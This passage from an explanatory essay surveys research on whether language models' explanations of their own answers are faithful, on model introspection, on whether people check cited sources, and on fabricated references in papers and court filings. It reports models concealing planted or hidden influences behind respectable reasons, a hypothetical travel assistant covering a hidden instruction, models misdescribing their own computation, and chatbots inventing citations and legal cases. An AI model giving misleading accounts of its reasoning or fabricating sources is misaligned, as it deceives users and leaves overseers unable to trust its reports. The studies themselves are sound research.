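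A summary also makes it harder to draw conclusions from what is missing. Suppose the instruction to prefer partner hotels affects 30 of every 100 recommendations. The full reasoning text mentions the instruction in 18 of those 30 cases, and the summary keeps half of these mentions. That leaves 82 full texts without a mention, of which 12, or 15%, belong to affected recommendations. Among the summaries, 91 have no mention, and 21 of those, or 23%, belong to affected recommendations. For a customer who reads only the summary, finding no mention therefore lowers the chance that the instruction affected the recommendation only from 30% to 23%.

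These numbers are invented, and users of a real product don't know the actual ones. The developer could measure how often summaries drop such mentions by comparing them with the full texts, but users can't see the full texts. A summary of a text like R1's on the insulin question could also list only the arguments for appointing a guardian, and the reader wouldn't learn that the reasoning had ended with the opposite choice.

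A summary is still useful when it contains something a person can check. If it lists a hotel at $80 a night and a three-night total of $260, the customer can see that the total should be $240 and can look up the nightly price on the hotel's own page. Both checks work even if the model chose the hotel for a reason other than the one in the summary.

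## Whether a model can explain its answer when asked

Users who see only a summary of the reasoning text, or none of it, can still ask the model "Why did you say that?" The model answers this question as it does any other, by predicting text that fits its context. The context includes the first answer but may not include the reasoning text that preceded it, because some chat software removes reasoning text before the next turn. Researchers call a model's account of its own answer a self-explanation, whether the model gives it on request or alongside the answer.

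A self-explanation is plausible if it seems to a reader like a sensible reason for the answer, and faithful if it names what led to the answer. Suppose the travel assistant recommends a hotel in Kampala because of its hidden instruction to prefer partner hotels. When the customer asks why, it replies that the hotel is central and has good reviews. Both claims may be true, and the explanation is plausible because many people would choose a hotel for those reasons. But it isn't faithful, because without the instruction the assistant would have recommended a different hotel.

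A model can give even a faithful explanation without introspection, meaning access to its own internal states. If the assistant replies that it favors partner hotels, it may be repeating an instruction in its context, which anyone who read the same text could do. A model can also correctly describe itself as a language model just because its training taught it to.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

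Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95. They found two paths running in parallel. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other used their last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it does give 95, but it isn't what the researchers found in the model. The reply is right only in that the model combined the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5.

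Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it developed its method without such a guide, as training adjusted its parameters until the sums came out right.

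This is only one sum, and people sometimes misdescribe their own reasoning too. But the same thing could easily happen with facts. The training text contains many examples of people citing an atlas or encyclopedia to support a fact, so a model can cite one to explain how it "knows" Uganda's capital, whatever produced the answer.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of an answer, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, got around this by planting the cause themselves. Their experiment works as follows:

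1. A model lists, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein is nearly always on the list.
2. The researchers ask again but insert a passage into the model's reasoning text, written in the first person, which gives a reason to leave Einstein out. The model continues from there as if it had written the passage.
3. They ask the model why it didn't mention Einstein.
4. A model judge decides whether the reply gives the planted reason and presents it as the model's own.

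The experiment used 50 questions of this kind and two kinds of planted reason. The extreme one was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, and the plausible one was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The table shows how often each model kept the item on its list despite the planted reason, and how often it disclosed that reason afterwards.

| Model | Kept the item (extreme) | Disclosed (extreme) | Kept the item (plausible) | Disclosed (plausible) |
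|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the planted text changed their answers. Half of the 30,000 follow-up questions were about the extreme reasons. On average, the models failed to disclose the extreme reason 92% of the time. They typically gave respectable reasons instead, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields.

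The disclosure rates for the plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing from the list, but 30,000 is the total number of answers with a planted reason. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of its answers with the plausible reason, so those had no omission to explain. If the count includes them, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the reason in about 63% of the cases where it left the item out, not 35%. The same correction barely changes the results for the extreme reasons, where the average rate of non-disclosure stays just above 90%.

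It's also unclear whether the models were unable to report the extreme reason or unwilling to. Post-training discourages assistants from expressing hatred, and a model was counted as disclosing the reason only if it repeated it as its own. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason four times as often as the extreme one, which suggests that it could often report a respectable planted reason. In a separate case study, the instructions told the model that its reasoning section was private. One published reply from the main experiment also mentions a private section, so the models there may have had a similar instruction, which would have given them some grounds for withholding the reason.

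This offers users little reassurance, because they most need to hear about the kind of influence that a model tends not to mention. In the case study, Hao and colleagues put an extreme reason for leaving out Abraham Lincoln in different places. When it was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 explained that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out. When it was in the system instructions, which users normally can't see, the model left Lincoln out and explained the choice with historical criteria. This is only one example, but it closely resembles the case of the travel assistant.

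Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during its explanations resembled patterns associated with sycophancy and, less strongly, dishonesty. The strongest correlation for any of the 50 items was 0.56. These results are weak evidence of deliberate concealment, since a polite reply to a puzzled user might well produce the same pattern.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

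Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model judges that a 45-year-old man with chest pain doesn't have heart disease, and explains that he is fairly young and has normal cholesterol. If the model really decides this way, someone who has read the explanation should be better at guessing its verdict on an otherwise similar man who is 65 and has high cholesterol.

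In the experiment, the observer is another language model. It sees the first question, the first model's answer, and a second question that differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

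If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. An increase from 0.90 to 0.93 would also give a gain of 0.30, because there were fewer errors to remove. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations reduced the observers' errors, by 11.0% to 36.5% when averaged over five observers, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. So the explanations carry information about how the models decide, but even the best model's explanations left nearly two thirds of the errors.

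Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while the gain from the explanations was 35.6%.

The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for predicting diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. One dilemma concerned a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle should have made it continue again, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

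Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. Roughly 6% to 15% of explanations did this, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates. Hidden bias doesn't seem to be the usual problem, although the dilemma looks like a case of it. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the second question changed the person's education or occupation. Changing race, sex or age made little difference.

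Any sensible explanation might help the observer, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
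| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than an outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. An outside model has only the question and the answer, so it has to infer which reasons would lead to that answer. A model explaining its own answer uses the same parameters that produced it, so it is more likely to mention the features it gives weight to. Reading its own reasoning text may also help, but that can't account for the whole advantage, because the Gemma models don't write any and still had one.

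The advantage is small, though. Another model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from having a reasonable account of the answer rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. It also isn't clear how well the results apply when a user asks for an explanation after getting an answer. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation that comes first can influence the answer.

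### How both findings can hold

Hao and colleagues looked at answers with an unusual cause and counted how often the model named it. Mayne and colleagues looked at ordinary answers and gave an explanation credit if it improved a prediction, which it can do without being right about the cause. For example, someone who wrongly believes that Claude carries the 1 will still correctly predict that it answers 94 to 36 + 58.

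Both results would follow if models mostly explain an answer by giving the reasons that normally go with it. In ordinary cases, those reasons often did affect the answer, since models learned to decide and to explain from much the same text. When something unusual affects the answer, the normal reasons still fit it, so the model gives them anyway. Suppose the travel assistant makes 95 of its 100 recommendations based on price and location, and the other five because of its hidden instruction. If it always cites price and location, its explanations will be useful predictors overall but wrong in the five cases where the customer had reason to worry.

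Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. The customer couldn't tell from a good average score whether a particular recommendation was one of the five.

### Acting on the stated reason

Some explanations make claims that can be tested directly. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose between short profiles and say what was missing from a profile they had rejected. In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a distractor on the list, because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When he added an irrelevant sentence instead, the model kept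 its original choice.

In 387 such cases with three models, switches that happened only with the missing fact were about 3.6 times as common as switches that happened only with the irrelevant sentence. But the difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six options instead of four. In the six-option test, the same irrelevant sentence attracted more choices when it was in the profile the model had criticized than when it was in one the model hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. A reader could catch that kind of error by checking the profile.

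In a related test, described in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), a model classifies a text, such as a film review, and then edits the text as little as possible to reverse its own classification. If its classification of the edited text does change, the model has identified something that matters to its decision. Among ten open models, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

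Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model identify its key reasons before making the edit. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's own answer less often. So prompting a model to identify its reasons first can make its explanation more convincing but less faithful.

### Whether models can observe their own computation

A model could in principle do more than guess at its reasons. When it writes an explanation, its attention mechanism can draw on the internal numbers it computed while processing the earlier text, as well as on the words themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can report on such internal states. Lindsey is the first author of the circuit study, but this is separate work. He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

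- It is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registered the state internally before putting it into words, so the report isn't just an impulse to say a certain word.

His method is called concept injection. To find a pattern for "bread", he records the model's internal activity when someone asks it about bread, and subtracts its average activity for other words. He then tells the model that he may inject a thought, adds the pattern to its activity, and asks whether it notices anything. A trial succeeds if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning bread and then identifies the concept.

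Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the best strength and point in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

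Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" beforehand, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Its answer therefore seems to depend on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the model also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind, when the real reason was the injected pattern.

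Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He warns that even in successful trials, the model may have invented everything in its answer except that it detected a concept and what the concept was. He didn't test the fourth condition directly. According to the 2026 version of the paper, injection puts models in a situation unlike any in their training or normal use.

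Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the experiment shows introspection. A model might notice something odd without being able to tell whether it is in the model's internal activity or in the text. To test this, they added a third kind of trial, in which they manipulated the text instead of the internal activity. Three open models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. This is a good objection, but the researchers couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used because it isn't accessible outside Anthropic.

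Singh and colleagues also make a more basic argument, that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Many researchers look for this kind of access, which means that a model has information about its internal state that nobody could work out from the input. But everything a model does depends on its internal states. For example, a model uses its internal representation of a film review to label the review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues think that introspection requires a second process that monitors the first, and that showing this takes evidence from inside the model. By this standard, the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations wouldn't count as introspection either.

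Other researchers have reproduced the basic detection result in open models, but it is sensitive to the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions that a model still did better than chance in a version of the test without a yes-or-no question. That makes a simple bias toward "yes" a less likely explanation, but it doesn't answer the objection about oddities in general.

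More recent work suggests that a model can report on only a small part of its computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word that the model might go on to say. In one test, researchers asked Claude to choose a sport silently, and the pattern for "soccer" became active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude reported rugby, which shows that its report depended on the pattern.

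These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and could pull facts out of a passage, but it almost entirely lost the ability to reason in several steps. Anthropic says simple factual recall also mostly happens without them. They can still affect it, though, since replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answer about the capital from Paris to Beijing. The method is also incomplete because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, according to the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

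### Training models to name what influenced them

If models learn to explain answers by imitating people, different training might teach them to explain their answers more faithfully. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this with two open models of 8 billion parameters. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, a model might answer that he wanted to help. Asked why he "secretly" stayed late, it might answer that he wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the word "secretly".

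During training, the model gets a reward if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer, or if it doesn't mention one that made no difference, so mentioning every insertion doesn't maximize its reward. The researchers then calculate the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it. Suppose 100 insertions change the answer and 100 don't. If the model mentions 83 of the first hundred and 17 of the second, the correlation is 0.83 − 0.17, or 0.66. If it mentions the same number of each, the correlation is zero.

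Before training, the correlation was close to zero. Afterwards it was 0.664 on new questions of the same kind, and up to 0.691 on question sets not used in training. Cheah and colleagues checked that the models didn't achieve this by copying the question or writing very short explanations.

They also trained a model only to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed its answer. It learned to do this about equally well, but it still didn't mention the influential words when asked to explain its answers. Detecting what affected an answer therefore appears to be a separate skill from including it in an explanation.

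The improvement didn't carry over well to other kinds of influence. Training on random words made the Llama model slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but it didn't help the Qwen model do so, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. The reward depends on knowing what influenced the answer, which the researchers knew only because they had inserted it. A developer could train a model to disclose a list of known influences and still have no assurance that it would disclose those nobody had thought of.

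### Asking where an answer came from

Identifying where it learned a fact is harder for a model than any of these tests, because its parameters don't record the source. Even perfect introspection would reveal at most how the parameters produced the answer. A reply such as "from my training data" is true but useless. If the model names a particular atlas, it is suggesting a likely place to find the fact, not recalling where it learned it. "Where could I confirm this?" is a better question, because the model has some chance of answering it correctly.

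If the answer came from a search, the retrieved pages may still be in the context, and the model can name one that contains the fact. This helps a reader find the passage, but the model may not have used that page to produce its answer. Asking again doesn't add independent evidence, because the first citation is now in the context too and the model can repeat it.

Asking for reasons is more useful when the answer is a judgment, because the reasons may imply something the user can test. If the travel assistant says it chose a hotel for its low price, the customer can start a new conversation, mention a cheaper hotel with similar reviews, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same, price probably wasn't the deciding factor. If it changes, price does affect the assistant's recommendations, but the hidden instruction may still have determined which hotels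 it considered.

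## Whether people check the sources they are given

When ChatGPT answered that Francis was still pope, anyone who opened the page it cited would have seen the mistake. A citation protects readers from such errors only if someone checks it, and experiments that record people's behavior suggest that they usually don't check.

### Trusting a footnote without looking at it

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers' software cut to at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one citation or five. The software found the citations by entering the finished answer into a Google search, so ChatGPT can't have used them to write it. In some groups, the software then replaced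 these pages with pages found for other people's questions, so the citations could be unrelated to the answer.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. In the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so any extra trust must have come from the bracketed numbers. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test that compared none, one and five citations treated about 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

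Participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations. Checking may have reduced their trust, but participants chose when to look, so they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, drawing on a theory that trusting someone means monitoring them less. Random citations may also lose their benefit once someone checks them. Answers with random citations that participants had checked scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

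Moving a mouse over a number barely counts as checking. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) recorded whether people opened the sources. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Participants had to exchange at least four rounds of messages with the chatbot and cite at least four different sources. The researchers varied only where the details of each source appeared. The table gives averages per participant.

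| Where the source details appeared | Times participants pointed at a source card | Times they opened a source | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a list hidden behind a button | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| On a card that popped up over the citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| In a list below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| In a sidebar next to the text | 33.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

The chatbot showed each participant about 26 citations. In every group, people's essays contained more citations than the number of sources they had opened, and those with the pop-up cards opened barely more than one source. When people opened a source, they spent an average of 15 to 20 seconds on it.

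They had some information about the sources they cited, because the cards showed a title, a website and a short extract. But such an extract, like the search snippets GPT-5.6 Luna relied on for its research reports, often doesn't show whether the source supports the claim.

Making sources more visible led people to point at them far more often but not to open them more often. The group with the hidden list opened the most sources, perhaps because clicking was the quickest way to see what a source was. The display had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the chatbot or how transparent they thought it was. It may have affected their essays, because as the number of citations rose, a model judge gave the sidebar group better marks for combining sources, relative to the group with the hidden list. But the number of citations depended partly on what participants asked, so this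 is weaker evidence than the comparison between displays.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) studied what makes people check. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, a French territory. The chatbot gave links to its sources, a button opened a Google search, and participants could use any other tool. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

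Most participants either always looked elsewhere or never did. Not counting AI tools, 82 visited web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, which makes sense, because people usually have to check an answer to find out that it's wrong. They were somewhat more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Trust in chatbots was the best predictor, and people who trusted them more were much less likely to visit other pages.

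Yazan and colleagues describe this as prior trust, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found three of them wrong might well report less trust in chatbots. Low trust could therefore be partly a result of checking as well as a reason for it.

People who checked an answer hardly ever used the chatbot's links. These links accounted for 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited, or roughly 20 visits for 1,194 answers. Most people ran their own search instead, which is often a better check than following the link.

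Searching didn't noticeably help, since participants who visited more ordinary pages were no more accurate. This result probably depends on the questions. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Venezuela has the second-highest plant diversity in South America. The right answer is Colombia, but a Wikipedia article also ranks Venezuela higher. People who found one page that agreed with the chatbot may have stopped there. On easier questions, a search would presumably correct more mistakes.

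Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, but their own analysis gives a reason for caution. Participants who consulted these tools clearly got more answers right, but that doesn't show that the tools helped. Suppose Ana consults a second chatbot on five of the six questions and Ben on one. If Ana gets more answers right, the second chatbot may have helped her, or she may just be better at this kind of question. A fairer test is whether the same person does better on the questions where they consult other tools more than usual, and in the experiment that difference was almost exactly zero.

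The link between using other AI tools and accuracy is a correlation, and a good part of it may come from the sort of person who uses several tools. A second AI tool could still be useful. People may turn to one mainly when a question is hard, which would hide a benefit. However, consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but had no clear relationship with accuracy when it was wrong, which is when a second opinion would have been most valuable.

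Half the participants used a warm chatbot that began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth didn't noticeably change whether people checked, but participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result. However, the effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may just make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

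### What people say about checking

At the end of the same experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. In response, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer seemed wrong, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. Browser records show that 54 people checked ordinary web pages for some answers but not others, while 82 checked them every time. Participants' stated rules would suggest far more selective checking than this, although someone who checks only suspicious answers might have found all six suspicious.

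A survey about clicking on sources has further problems. Respondents have to remember something they do quickly and without much thought, and many want to appear careful. They may also disagree about whether hovering over a citation to read its address counts as checking.

Survey figures on how often people check sources depend on the wording of the question, even when people answer honestly and behave the same way. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations looked at one at least once, and those 83 did so for an average of only 2.3 of their ten answers. In a survey of this group, 42% could truthfully have said yes to "Do you ever look at the sources?", but only about 10% to "Did you look at the sources for the last answer you read?" The figure also changes if a survey includes people who rarely see AI answers, or counts a separate web search as checking. Percentages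 from different surveys are comparable only if the questions, the kinds of people surveyed and the definitions of checking match.

Logged figures vary just as widely, because each experiment counted something different.

| What counts as checking | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at a citation at least once in ten answers | Ding and colleagues | 42% of people |
| Pointing at a citation for a given answer | Ding and colleagues | 10% of answers |
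| Opening a cited source | He and Liu | 1.2 to 4.5 times per essay, with about 26 citations shown |
| Visiting any other page, including AI tools | Yazan and colleagues | About 63% of answers |
| Following one of the chatbot's own links | Yazan and colleagues | About 2% of answers at most |

The 63% is probably much higher than the rate in everyday life. Participants knew that the extension was recording their browsing, they had a search button in front of them, and the bonus gave them a reason to answer correctly. Most people who started the survey also left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

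### Fabricated references in published research

Participants in these experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer. Researchers have more at stake because they publish their references under their own names. Fabricated references can show whether researchers check their sources, because nobody can read a paper that doesn't exist. If a fabricated reference is published, the authors, reviewers and editors either didn't look it up or didn't act on what they found.

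Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), which are arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The method works roughly like this:

1. Software looks up the title of each reference in two large databases of academic work. This finds 95.1% of them.
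2. A language model removes references that aren't to academic work, such as news articles, and tidies up titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% remain unmatched.
3. The researchers search for the rest on Google Scholar. They accept a reference if they find a clear match, or if several other papers cite a work with the same title.
4. They compare the share that is still unmatched with the share in papers from before chatbots were common.

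The last step matters because some real references never match, for instance when a database doesn't cover an obscure journal. This share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treat the excess as fabricated:

fabricated references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references

Suppose a collection has 100,000 references, and the unmatched share has risen from 1.2% to 1.5%. The estimate would be that 300 of the 1,500 unmatched references are fabricated, but the method can't identify which ones.

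By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. That came to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. The precision of that number is misleading because the last four months are a projection, and almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result.

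They consider the estimate a lower bound because they looked only for titles that don't exist. A fabricated title that several papers have repeated would also pass the third step. But papers from 2025 cite some work so new that the databases may not list it yet, which could inflate the excess, though the Google Scholar search should find much of that work.

The evidence that AI caused the rise is strong but indirect. The timing fits, and subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44. The same relationship holds across individual papers. But Zhao and colleagues can't show that AI produced any particular reference, and an author might use a chatbot to polish the prose and get the references from somewhere else.

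Most of the fabricated references were spread thinly across many papers, and few papers cited mostly fakes. This suggests that many authors used a list of mostly real references without looking up each one. The rate of fabricated references was higher among authors with few earlier publications and in papers with one author or a small team. A large team has more people who might notice a fake, although large and small teams differ in other ways too.

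Later checks caught few of the fabricated references. Papers rejected by arXiv's moderators had about 4.5 times as many as accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. This isn't very surprising, since moderators don't set out to check references. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after peer review and editing.

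Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues counted individual fakes instead. Their research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026 covers about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. As Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains, the researchers used AI to separate real fabrications from formatting differences, such as shortened titles. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose quickly:

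| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

An audit of medical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, so most affected papers had only one or two. Topaz mentions one extreme case in HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, a paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake.

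To test the software, three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing how it had classified them. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, the software's precision was 91%, meaning about 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated were. On that basis, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references were false alarms. The test didn't measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

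Topaz and colleagues' count may have missed many fabricated references. They found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At an average of about 39 references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive in August 2025 was 0.27%, about twenty times as high. Part of the gap may come from false alarms in Zhao and colleagues' estimate, which includes anything that made titles harder to match, and part probably comes from fakes that Topaz and colleagues' stricter method overlooked. Both studies show a steep rise, which is better established than either estimate of the level.

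Topaz and colleagues can say that a reference doesn't exist, but not where it came from. They list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible explanations, in a passage quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. These explanations can overlap, because paper mills existed before chatbots and may now use them. The sharpest rise in fake references began in mid-2024, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' data.

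Computing researchers also publish papers with invented references. Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked references by hand in papers from a leading conference on computing education, looking for demonstrably false details such as impossible page ranges and invented titles. They confirmed 3 AI-fabricated references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers. In 2026, 2.3% of papers had at least one. Rao and colleagues cite an audit of three conferences on language processing, a field whose researchers presumably know better than most that language models invent references. The share of papers with such references at those conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

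These figures don't measure what share of researchers check their references. A paper with no fabricated references may have authors who were careful, who never used AI, or who copied a chatbot's list without checking it and happened to get real references. Even if 2.6% of papers contain a fabricated reference, the share of authors who didn't check every reference could be far higher.

Few people seem to correct the record later either. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

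### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a stronger reason to check than researchers do, because an opponent is paid to find their mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

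The case received wide publicity, but many others followed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions around the world that deal with AI-fabricated material, mostly citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, with some 90% of the decisions written in 2025. The total reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five cases a day throughout 2026.

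The October figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and has an interest in selling ways to verify it. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. Most of these don't involve professionals, because 885 concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 587 US cases that involved a lawyer:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
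| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, or about one in five. Many of the others ended with a warning, an order to explain or a payment. In lawyers' cases that involved money, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. These amounts can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

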